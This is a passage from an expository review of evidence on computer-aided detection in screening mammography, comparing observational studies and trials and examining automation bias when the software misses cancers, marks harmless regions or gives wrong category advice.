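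By then most American clinics were replacing film with digital images, and defenders of CAD could still argue that the earlier studies were out of date because they had tested it with film. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied only digital mammograms, using 625,625 examinations from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists, at 66 facilities, had read 495,818 of these with CAD and 129,807 without. This study was also observational, but it compared examinations with and without CAD over the same years, whereas Fenton's before-and-after figures compared different periods.

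| | With CAD (95% interval) | Without CAD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% (83.6–86.9) | 87.3% (84.5–89.7) |
| Specificity | 91.6% (91.0–92.2) | 91.4% (90.6–92.0) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.06 (3.8–4.4) | 4.10 (3.6–4.6) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 (0.68–0.84) | 0.62 (0.50–0.78) |
| Recalls per 100 | 8.7 (8.1–9.4) | 9.1 (8.4–9.8) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. After adjustment, the odds of finding a cancer with CAD were 0.99 times the odds without it, with an interval of 0.84 to 1.15. That interval rules out the 20% gain that supporters had taken from the sequential studies, which makes this result more informative than the null result of 2007. Radiologists found more DCIS with CAD (1.2 cases per 1,000 instead of 0.9), but no more invasive cancers. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the findings,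 which answers much of the objection about learning.

The most worrying result concerns 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, usually because only some of the sites where they worked had it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD (95% interval 81.0–85.6) and 89.6% without it (86.0–93.1). Their odds of detecting a cancer with CAD were about half their odds without it (odds ratio 0.53, interval 0.29–0.97). Specificity was about the same, so the lower sensitivity did not come with many fewer false alarms. Lehman and colleagues suspect that readers more easily overlook a visible cancer when the software leaves it unmarked, as some reader experiments had found.

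This comparison keeps the radiologist constant but not the clinic or the patients. It also depends on few cancers, because half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their examinations and the whole group read only 45,990 mammograms without it. At the study's average cancer rate, those mammograms would have included about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed around two dozen. About 14 more misses would have eliminated the difference. The upper end of the interval, 0.97, is barely below the value for no effect, and Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup analysis. Clinics may also have used CAD on harder cases, and the patients differed. A third of the examinations without CAD were of Asian or Pacific Islander women, compared with 7% of those with it. The researchers adjusted for ethnicity, but they could not adjust for everything that differed between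 sites.

Lehman's team also estimated a normalized area under the part of the ROC curve that covers the false-positive rates seen in practice. The area was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without, and the difference was statistically significant. The 2007 study also found a smaller area with CAD, but the pattern behind it was different. Radiologists using CAD in that study recalled more healthy women and lost no sensitivity, while those in the 2015 study recalled no more women and may have lost some sensitivity. If CAD harmed reading in one simple way, the two patterns should be more alike.

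### Favorable and neutral results

Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, North Carolina, published the main reply to the 2007 study. His practice had two radiologists read each mammogram until 2003, when it switched to one radiologist with CAD. He compared 112,413 mammograms from the first period with 118,808 from the second. The same nine radiologists had done the first readings in one period and the CAD readings in the other, so differences between radiologists could not explain the result. They were also far more practiced than Fenton's, having read an average of 13,201 mammograms with CAD. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, gives the results:

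| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two readers | 10.2% | 81.4% | 4.12 |
| After the second reader | 11.9% | 88.0% | 4.46 |
| One reader with CAD | 10.6% | 90.4% | 4.20 |

Although sensitivity rose by nine points with CAD and recalls rose by only four per 1,000 women, the number of cancers found hardly changed, rising from 4.12 to 4.20 per 1,000. Dividing cancers found by sensitivity gives the total number of known cancers, which was about 5.1 per 1,000 in the first period and 4.6 in the second. Most of the apparent gain in sensitivity therefore comes from a fall in known misses, from about 0.9 per 1,000 to 0.4. If the total had stayed at 5.1, sensitivity with CAD would have been about 83%. CAD may have prevented those misses, but there may also have been fewer cancers to find in the second period, or the practice may have learned of fewer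 of the cancers it missed.

In 2004 Gur and colleagues, who had run the large laboratory study of prevalence, reported on 24 radiologists at an academic practice before and after it introduced CAD. Across more than 115,000 mammograms, the recall rate was 11.4% both with and without CAD. Radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without CAD and 3.55 with it, a 1.7% increase with a confidence interval from −11% to +19%. Seven radiologists who each read more than 8,000 mammograms showed no clear change either. This neutral result came from a single practice and was published three years before Fenton's paper.

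An experiment by Elodia Cole and colleagues helps to explain how CAD could have so little effect. In it, 29 radiologists each read 300 digital mammograms, half of them with cancer, first without CAD and then with it (Yee, 2014, *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*). Fourteen used one commercial system and 15 used another. The area under the curve went from 0.71 to 0.72 in both groups. Sensitivity rose from 49% to 51% in one group and from 51% to 53% in the other, while specificity fell by one or two points. None of these changes was statistically significant.

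The software had marked about three-quarters of the cancers, while the radiologists alone called only half of them positive. On average, then, more than a fifth of the cancers had a mark but no positive reading from the unaided radiologist. The marks could have helped with these cancers, yet the radiologists left their rating unchanged in about 98% of all cases. Four radiologists in each group did improve significantly, and they were not the less experienced ones.

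Readers have good reason to be skeptical of CAD marks, and in the Texas study they dismissed 97.4% of them. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, a radiologist would have to find one helpful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones in every 1,000 women. At that ratio, dismissing a mark is nearly always correct, but doing so habitually defeats the purpose of the aid. Cole's readers dismissed correct marks even though half of their cases had cancer, so low prevalence cannot fully explain why readers dismiss them.

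### One reader with CAD against two readers

The main randomized trial took place in Britain. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Gilbert and colleagues tested whether one reader with CAD could match the two readers that British screening normally uses. It was an equivalence trial, so success meant showing that the two procedures performed about equally well.

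The trial included 31,057 women at three English centers, all screened with film. The researchers randomly assigned them to double reading, single reading with CAD or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the women had their mammograms read both ways, so the main comparison was between two readings of the same images. This removes differences between patients, a problem in all the observational studies. According to NEJM Clinician, the readers included radiologists, other doctors and specially trained technologists, and when the two readers in the double-reading arm disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers decided.

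Screening found 227 cancers among the women who had both double reading and single reading with CAD. Double reading caught 199 of them and single reading with CAD caught 198, but these were not all the same cancers. Each cancer was found by at least one procedure, so both must have found 170, with 29 found only by double reading and 28 only by single reading with CAD. The recall rate was 3.4% for double reading and 3.9% for single reading with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference of about five recalls per 1,000 women. The sensitivities of about 87% are too high in absolute terms because the 227 cancers exclude any that both procedures missed.

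This is the best result for CAD in any large study, and it seems to conflict with the American findings. That is partly because Gilbert and colleagues compared CAD with a second human reader, while Fenton and Lehman compared it with reading without CAD. Gilbert's trial had no arm in which one person read alone, so it could not measure how much CAD added to a single reader. If a single British reader finds fewer cancers than two, as earlier research suggested, then CAD must have made up the difference. Yee (2008), in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, quotes the researchers as drawing that inference for places where single reading is standard. The inference is reasonable, but how much a second reader adds depends on the program. In Gromet's practice, for example, the second reader raised detection by 8%, from 4.12 to 4.46 per 1,000, and CAD did not match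 that.

The trial showed that a British screening service short of readers could replace the second reader with CAD, though this would lead to somewhat more recalls. An American clinic with one reader per mammogram needed to know whether to add CAD to that reader, and the observational studies are more relevant to that question despite their weaker designs.

### The results side by side

| Study | Comparison | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
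|---|---|---|---|
| Gur, 2004 | One practice, before and with CAD | 114 → 114 | 3.49 → 3.55 |
| Fenton, 2007 | Seven facilities, before and with CAD | 101 → 132 | 4.15 → 4.20 |
| Gromet, 2008 | First of two readers, then one reader with CAD | 102 → 106 | 4.12 → 4.20 |
| Fenton, 2011 | 25 facilities, before and with CAD | 84 → 89 | 3.6 → 3.2 |
| Lehman and colleagues | Readings without and with CAD | 91 → 87 | 4.10 → 4.06 |
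| Gilbert and colleagues | Two readers, then one reader with CAD | 34 → 39 | 7.1 → 7.0 |

In the first five rows, where CAD supported a single reader, detection never rose by more than 0.1 cancers per 1,000. A 20% gain would have been about 0.8 per 1,000. The studies have different weaknesses, so a large benefit is unlikely to have been hidden in all of them. CAD could still have raised detection by a few percent or lowered it slightly. Its effect on recalls seems to vary by clinic, from none to a substantial increase.

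Reviews have reached different conclusions, partly because they include different kinds of study. The scoping review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a systematic review in which most studies that added CAD to a single reader found higher sensitivity and more recalls. A 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, which Lehman and colleagues cite, found a significant increase in recalls but no significant gain in cancers detected. More recently, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* concluded that traditional CAD may have improved performance little or not at all. These findings all concern software that predates the newer AI systems, which researchers have since tested in separate trials.

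By the time Lehman's team published, CAD cost the United States more than $400 million a year, and radiologists in the BCSC used it on 83% of screening mammograms. In an editorial accompanying the paper, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for CAD (Imaging Technology News, 2015). The separate fee later disappeared, but CAD was still paid for as part of the mammogram. Kaiser Permanente refused to pay separately for CAD before 2017 but accepted it from then on as part of the standard mammography charge, according to its *Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Mammography* (2016). The billing codes in Blue Cross Blue Shield of Mississippi's *Computer-Aided Detection in Conjunction with Digitized Screen-Film Mammography or Full-Field Digital Mammography*, last reviewed in November 2025, still cover a mammogram "including computer-aided detection (CAD) when performed".

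## What happens when the aid fails to mark a target?

In a statement from Group Health Research Institute (2015), Lehman suggested that CAD leads readers to ignore suspicious lesions that it leaves unmarked. If so, when the software misses a cancer, a reader using it is more likely to miss that cancer than a reader working without it.

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers recalled 82% of the cancers that the software had marked in the right place and only 15% of the others. Dependence on the marks could explain some of this gap, but the unmarked cancers were probably also fainter. Separating the two effects requires the recall rate for the same cancers without CAD.

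### The same 60 cases with and without CAD

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied how often the reader fails when the software has already failed. They approached CAD as reliability engineers, who treat the reader and the software as two components of one system. An earlier British trial led by Paul Taylor of University College London had tested R2's ImageChecker with 50 readers, but the software had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers. The engineers therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had missed the cancer in 20 of those 30, leaving nine cases with no marks at all and marking only the wrong places in the other 11.

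Twenty readers from Taylor's trial, based at three British screening centers, read the new set with CAD. Nobody told them that the software would do worse than before. To keep them from noticing, the researchers made the set the same size as the earlier ones, with similar numbers of cancers and of correctly marked cancers. On average, the readers recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% with CAD in Taylor's trial. Either the missing marks had misled them or the cases were unusually hard. To find out which, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD.

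| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Readers without CAD recalled 68% of the cancers, so the difficulty of the cases explained only part of the poor result. The gap between the groups was widest for cancers with no marks, at 25 percentage points. It was statistically significant for these cancers and for wrongly marked ones, but not for correctly marked ones. Readers with CAD were significantly better at clearing healthy women whose mammograms had no marks.

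Six experienced readers reviewed all 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded from their judgments that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Among the remaining unmarked cancers, readers recalled 33% with CAD and 54% without it. The gap is nearly as large as before, but it is now based on only five cancers, because four of the six excluded cancers were unmarked.

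A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second experiment only after seeing the results of the first. Both groups had seven radiographers, but the group with CAD also had 12 radiologists and one breast clinician, while the group without it had six radiologists and six breast clinicians. Alberdi and colleagues considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. Yet the readers with CAD recalled fewer cancers than the other group even when the software had marked them correctly, and a missing mark cannot explain that difference.

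Perhaps they were a stricter group. Calculated from the rates in the table, their criterion, c, was about 0.3 higher than the other group's on cases with marks, whether or not the marks were in the right place, and about 0.5 higher on cases without marks. By this rough measure, more than half of the shift on unmarked cases could be a general difference between the groups, and the rest is specific to the absence of marks.

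An aid that misses two-thirds of cancers is also unrealistic, and these readers were used to a better one. The experiment therefore mainly tests what happens when an aid gets worse without warning. Only 10 of the 20 readers filled in the questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, although it had missed about twice as many. Five found its marks more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting.

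### The same radiologists with and without CAD

A study led by Stephen Taplin, published in 2006, avoided the problem of unequal groups by having the same 19 radiologists read every case both ways, in sessions six months apart. The 341 mammograms came from 114 women who stayed free of cancer for two years, 114 who developed it within a year and 113 who developed it in the following year. Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* gives the sensitivities for cancers that appeared within a year:

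| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software marked | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Cancers it left unmarked | 37.4% | 30.1% |
| All cancers | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The later cancers showed a similar pattern, and in both groups the effect of CAD differed significantly between marked and unmarked cancers. The seven-point loss on unmarked cancers is much smaller than the 25-point loss in the British experiment, and it is probably the better guide to ordinary use because each radiologist served as their own control. Even so, radiologists using CAD missed about a fifth of the unmarked cancers they would have found alone, while the marks helped them find hardly any more. Specificity rose slightly with CAD. Taplin suggested that radiologists may have been deferring to the software instead of trusting their own interpretation.

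Earlier work had suggested the same. Zheng (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, tested how well radiologists found masses and clusters of calcium specks with different computer cues. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, take these results as strong evidence that incorrect output biased the readers. In a second experiment, published in 2004, Zheng's group found that radiologists were more likely to miss masses in places without a cue, but few radiologists took part and 45 of the 110 images contained a mass.

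### How an average of zero can hide gains and losses

Taylor's trial found no significant effect of CAD on sensitivity or specificity. Its 50 readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) each read 180 cases with CAD and without it, in random order, at least a week apart. Of the 60 cancers, 40 came from routine screening and 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists could identify on the earlier mammogram. Taylor's team also found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

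Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the data to see whether gains and losses had canceled each other out. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's ability without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

The researchers then fitted two statistical models, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without it. Each model estimated the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. They subtracted the estimate without CAD from the estimate with CAD to get the software's effect for every combination of ability and difficulty. A plot of these effects showed gains in one region and losses in another. The researchers used it to choose cutoffs that separated the six most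 able readers from the other 44 and the 15 hardest cancers from the other 45.

With CAD, the 44 less able readers' sensitivity on the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more correct recalls in 1,977 readings. The six best readers' sensitivity on the hard cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer correct recalls in 89 readings. Assuming no change for the other combinations of reader and cancer, the net gain is 19 correct recalls in about 3,000 readings, or 0.6 points, which is too small for a comparison of averages to detect. But the six best readers' loss was larger than their 11-point lead without CAD, when they recalled 40% of the hard cancers and the others recalled 29%.

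The size of this loss is doubtful. The estimate comes from only six readers, and the researchers drew the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were, so the true uncertainty is greater than the interval suggests. They also chose the six using the same unaided readings that served as the baseline. Nearly everyone found the easier cancers, so a reader could score well partly through luck with the hard ones, and that luck probably wouldn't recur in another reading, with or without CAD. Luck probably mattered, because Alberdi and colleagues report that readers in this trial reversed their own decision about whether to recall a woman in about 28% of cases.

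Povyakalo and colleagues reject this explanation because ability had no statistically significant correlation with sensitivity. But the p-value was 0.08, and a test with only 50 readers could have missed a real correlation. If missing marks caused the harm, the best readers' losses should also have been largest on cancers that the software failed to mark. These readers did significantly worse with CAD on interval cancers, by 12 points, but CAD had no significant effect on their results for unmarked or wrongly marked cancers considered separately. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. It gives good reason not to treat an average effect of zero as proof that readers ignored the software, but the claim that CAD harms the best readers needs to be tested in a new trial.

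### Ending the search early or dismissing what they saw

A missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer (an error of omission) in two ways. The reader might stop searching too soon and never look at the cancer. Or the reader might notice something suspicious, see that the software has not marked it, and decide it is harmless.

The best evidence that people stop searching early comes from experiments with volunteers. In 2012 Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked people's eyes as they searched for a letter T among Ls. Some of the people had computer marks to guide them. They looked at less of the display and missed unmarked targets more often than people who had no aid.

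In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment with real mammograms, pasting a picture of a cancer into some of them. The participants were not radiologists, and they had only one cancer to learn. In the first experiment, 24 people searched without an aid. In the next, 24 others sometimes saw a red box on the image and were told it would most likely highlight the cancer if there was one. At 2% prevalence, each person in this group judged 5,000 images, 100 of which contained the cancer. The box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these, appeared somewhere else in 20 and was absent from 20.

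| | Cancers missed at 2% prevalence | Cancers missed at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| No aid (separate group) | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Aid, box around the cancer | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Aid, box somewhere else | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| Aid, no box | 25.8% | 1.7% |

When cancers were rare, people using the aid missed far more of the cancers it failed to box than people working without the aid missed. Averaged over all 100 cancers, the group with the aid missed 11.5%, so the correct boxes brought no overall benefit. The harm would have been easy to overlook in a test at 50% prevalence, where people with the aid found nearly every cancer, boxed or not.

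Response times also suggest early stopping. At 2% prevalence, people with the aid took an average of 0.67 seconds to clear a normal image that had no box, while the group with no aid took 0.93 seconds. But the group with the aid had five times as many rare-cancer images to practise on, which may account for some of the difference.

The result was less clear when the task was closer to a radiologist's. In later experiments Kunar and colleagues used eight different masses, four cancerous and four benign. At 2% prevalence, people with the aid missed 16% of the cancers on images without a box, and a separate group with no aid missed 20%. The people with the aid also raised false alarms on 32% of normal images without a box, compared with 13% for the group with no aid. They were much more willing to report a mass, which could have kept their miss rate low even if they searched less carefully.

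These experiments also gave some evidence that people may detect a cancer but dismiss it as benign when the software marks another place. Whenever participants reported a mass, they had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. With both prevalence levels combined, they correctly classified 72% of the cancers they reported when the box was around the cancer and 74% when the image had no box, but only 60% when the box was somewhere else.

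In Taylor's trial, readers who were unsure about a healthy woman's case when they read it without CAD tended to move towards "no recall" when they read it with CAD. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that the readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. But an uncertain decision about a healthy woman is likely to improve on another reading even without CAD, and Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may have been random. They found no such pattern for women with cancer.

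Which of these errors is more likely may depend on when the marks appear. In mammography, readers usually search the image without the aid first, so they would have to relax in anticipation of help to stop early. To dismiss a doubtful finding, they need only change their minds after seeing the marks. If the marks appear with the image from the start, as Kunar's boxes did, they can influence the search itself. Few studies have measured how the display of such aids changes where people look, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, which concerns radiologists reading chest X-rays. Which error matters more in the clinic is therefore largely unknown.

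### Why the absence of a mark can be good evidence

Relying on an unmarked mammogram may be a reasonable response to the software. Suppose that 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and that the software marks 90% of cancers, a figure that Alberdi and colleagues cite from an evaluation of ImageChecker. The software also puts about two marks on the average case, so most healthy women's mammograms have at least one. Suppose that 27% have none, which is within the range of 23–41% that the researchers give for the sets in Taylor's trial. For 100,000 women, the numbers are:

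| | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 450 | 72,635 | 0.62% |
| Unmarked | 50 | 26,865 | 0.19% |
| All | 500 | 99,500 | 0.50% |

A mark raises the chance of cancer only from 0.50% to 0.62%, because healthy women get marks almost as often as women with cancer. The absence of marks lowers it by nearly two-thirds, to 0.19%. The chance may be even lower, because the software would have marked the wrong place in some of the 50 cases where it missed the cancer. A reader who has learned to disregard marks but relax when there are none is therefore using the more informative part of the software's output.

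A reader who relies on the absence of marks also recalls fewer healthy women. In the British experiment, readers with CAD recalled 6% of the healthy women without marks, and readers without CAD recalled 12%. For unmarked cancers, the recall rates were 21% and 46%. If the same differences applied to the unmarked women in the table, relying on the absence of marks would avoid about 1,600 false alarms and miss 12 or 13 more cancers, or roughly 130 false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed. Fenton's team estimated that finding one more cancer with CAD takes 157 recalls. Anyone who thinks that is too many has reason to consider relying on the absence of marks as well. However, the laboratory recall rates are far from those of a clinic, and part of the difference between readers with and without CAD may come from the unequal groups.

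The calculation also assumes that the reader knows how often the software misses cancers. In Taylor's trial, each set of 60 cases included one or two unmarked cancers and 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases. In the later experiment, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Readers who reasonably relied on their experience from the trial would have underestimated how likely an unmarked case was to be cancer, since nothing in the session indicated that the proportion had changed.

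### When person and software miss the same cancers

Even if the software really does mark 90% of cancers, that average can mislead a reader who is unsure about a particular one. The reader needs to know how often the software marks cancers that look equally doubtful. In Taylor's trial, that was much less often:

| | Easier cancers (45) | Hard cancers (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Six best readers, without CAD | 92% | 40% |
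| Other 44 readers, without CAD | 90% | 29% |
| Software alone | 82% | 27% |

The software tends to miss the same cancers that people miss, which Povyakalo and colleagues consider a weakness in a tool meant to catch human errors. In Taplin's study, radiologists who saw no marks found 83% of the cancers that the software could mark but only 37% of those it could not.

The software in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* correctly marked 80 (94%) of the cancers that the original screening had detected, but only 38% of all 315 cancers in the sample. That means it correctly marked about 17% of the cancers that the original screening had not detected, though some of these may not have been visible at the time. In this sample, 35% of the cancer cases and 36% of the normal cases had no marks, so the absence of marks gave no information about whether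 a woman had cancer.

Newer software can have the same weakness. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation*, an aid for chest X-rays detected 42 of 45 distinct lesions but only 10 of 20 obscure ones. At least one reader in the study found 12 of the 13 lesions the aid missed. A reader who trusted the absence of a mark might have missed those 12.

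Suppose a reader sees a faint shadow and judges the chance of cancer to be 5%. If the software marks 90% of such cancers and leaves 27% of similar harmless shadows unmarked, the absence of a mark lowers the chance to about 1.9%, and the reader might reasonably decide against a recall. But if the software marks only 27% of cancers this faint, and marks equally faint harmless shadows just as often, the absence of a mark leaves the chance at 5%. A reader who uses the 90% figure in this case will dismiss the shadow without good reason.

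Because of this overlap, the correct marks also add little. In Taplin's study, CAD raised sensitivity by 0.4 percentage points for marked cancers and lowered it by 7.3 percentage points for unmarked ones. If those changes applied to the 450 marked and 50 unmarked cancers above, readers would find about two more of the marked cancers and four fewer of the unmarked ones. Overall, they would find about two fewer cancers with an aid that marks 90% of them than with no aid.

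For the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study, sensitivity was 6.3 points lower with CAD. If missing marks alone caused this drop, the cancers that the software failed to mark would have to account for all of it. If the software marked 90% of cancers, sensitivity for the unmarked ones would have to fall by 63 points. If it marked 75%, sensitivity for the unmarked ones would have to fall by 25 points, which is as large as the gap in the British experiment and more than three times the loss that Taplin found.

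## What happens when the aid marks something harmless or gives wrong advice?

False marks can lead to two opposite errors. A person may accept a false mark and report a harmless object as a target, or, after seeing many false marks, may start ignoring all marks, including correct ones (the cry-wolf effect). The radiologists in the Texas study, who dismissed 97.4% of CAD marks, seem closer to the second error. In experiments where the aid gives an opinion on what a finding means, people have mostly made the first.

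### How false alarms affect compliance and reliance

In Meyer's account of warnings, compliance should depend only on an aid's PPV, and reliance only on how often its unmarked cases are free of targets. False alarms would then weaken only compliance, and misses would weaken only reliance.

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings. They found these hardest to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging, as a mark on a mammogram is.

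The gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues shows the effects of false alarms in more detail. The 32 students had to keep a moving target in place with a joystick while checking whether a gauge reading had left its safe range. One group worked unaided, and three had an aid that announced failures aloud. The aid with many false alarms was right in 40 of its 72 alarms, a PPV of 56%.

| Aid | True alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Unannounced failures noticed | d′ |
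|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 3.03 |
| Always right | 96% | | | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 93% | 35% | | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 100% | | 95% | 2.61 |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms showed a small cry-wolf effect, ignoring 7% of the true alarms, while students whose alarms were always genuine ignored 4% or none. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid also made the opposite error, accepting about a third of the false alarms. They did worse than students with no aid, and accepting false alarms contributed more to this than ignoring true ones.

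False alarms also weakened reliance, which Meyer's rule does not predict. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students did not need to check the gauge when it was silent. The researchers had also told them that it tended to err toward false alarms. Yet even on trials with no alarm, they did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept checking the gauge.

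One possible reason is that the aid was so extreme. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, therefore tested aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, a stand-in for baggage screening, after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". The researchers measured compliance as the shift in the criterion, c, from unaided trials to trials with a red cue, and reliance as the corresponding shift for a green cue. Compliance was about the same whether the green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, but reliance depended on the accuracy of the red cues. Two groups saw green cues that were right 90% of the time. Students relied on these cues when 95% of the red cues were right, but not at all when only 75% were.

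This seems to conflict with the mammography evidence, in which readers dismissed most marks but still appeared reassured by the absence of a mark. The conditions were very different, though. Half of the grids contained a target, and the students learned after every trial whether the cue had been right. Radiologists seldom get such feedback, so little in their daily work weakens their reliance on the aid in the same way.

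Ignoring alarms in proportion to their unreliability is a poor strategy. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* tested 138 students with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. A person who matches probabilities responds to about three-quarters of alarms when three-quarters are genuine. If they can't check the alarms, they will be right 62.5% of the time, while responding to every alarm would make them right 75% of the time. Matching does the most harm when targets are rare. If one alarm in 100 is genuine, someone who responds to one in 100 at random will miss 99% of the targets the aid has found. Readers of mammograms can avoid this if they keep checking each mark against the image.

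### Why a false mark is usually easier to correct than a missing one

A false mark directs the reader to a particular spot, which the reader can examine, compare with the other view or the other breast, and dismiss within seconds. To make up for a missing mark, the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no aid. In the British experiment with 60 difficult cases, when CAD falsely marked a healthy woman's mammogram, readers using CAD cleared her at least as often as readers without it.

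Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, found a similar asymmetry with a current commercial system. Ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the AI and again with it six weeks later. The cases included real errors by the system rather than planted ones. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and falsely marked 14 healthy women.

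When the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Among the 14 healthy women the AI had falsely marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The typical reader correctly cleared three of these women without the AI and five or six with it.

A false mark may help readers when the display gives it a low suspicion score. The system marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it. A score of 35 may have reassured readers who were already worried about the same spot.

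But readers may have become stricter in the second round. They recalled fewer women both when the AI had missed a cancer and when it had marked something harmless, which a higher criterion would explain. The round with the AI always came second, and only six of the 60 cases were normal and unmarked, too few to show whether readers had become stricter on those too. The eye-tracking data do little to settle the question, because readers' gaze rested on each point for 0.54 seconds on falsely marked cases and 0.56 seconds without the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as inferring a "quicker, more superficial review", but a difference of 0.02 seconds is weak evidence for that.

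False marks slow readers down even when they reject them. Median reading time in this study rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

Knowing where to look helps only a reader who can recognize what is there. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested this with scans of blood vessels in the brain. An aneurysm is a bulge in a vessel wall, and some harmless variations in anatomy look much like one. Nine readers judged 20 cases with and without AI marks. For the falsely marked cases, the number of readings that called the scan unremarkable was:

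| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without the AI, the inexperienced readers cleared these scans as well as the other two groups did, but they seem to have been less sure of their reasons. Each group had about three readers, so one unusually suggestible person could account for much of the difference. Still, the pattern fits what happens when an aid gives advice on how to classify a finding.

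### Advice on what a finding means

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Categories 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 are suspicious. An aid that suggests a category offers an answer to the same question the radiologist is trying to answer, and looking at the image again may not settle whether that answer is right.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes.

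| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the advice was right | Correct category when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave the wrong category more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias for such cases, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

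The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram they graded. Without unaided readings for comparison, these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from good advice raising accuracy and how much from bad advice lowering it. Requiring the exact category is also a strict test, since confusing a 1 with a 2 makes no difference to the patient. Still, a fall of about 60 points among inexperienced readers is too large for the choice of cases alone to explain.

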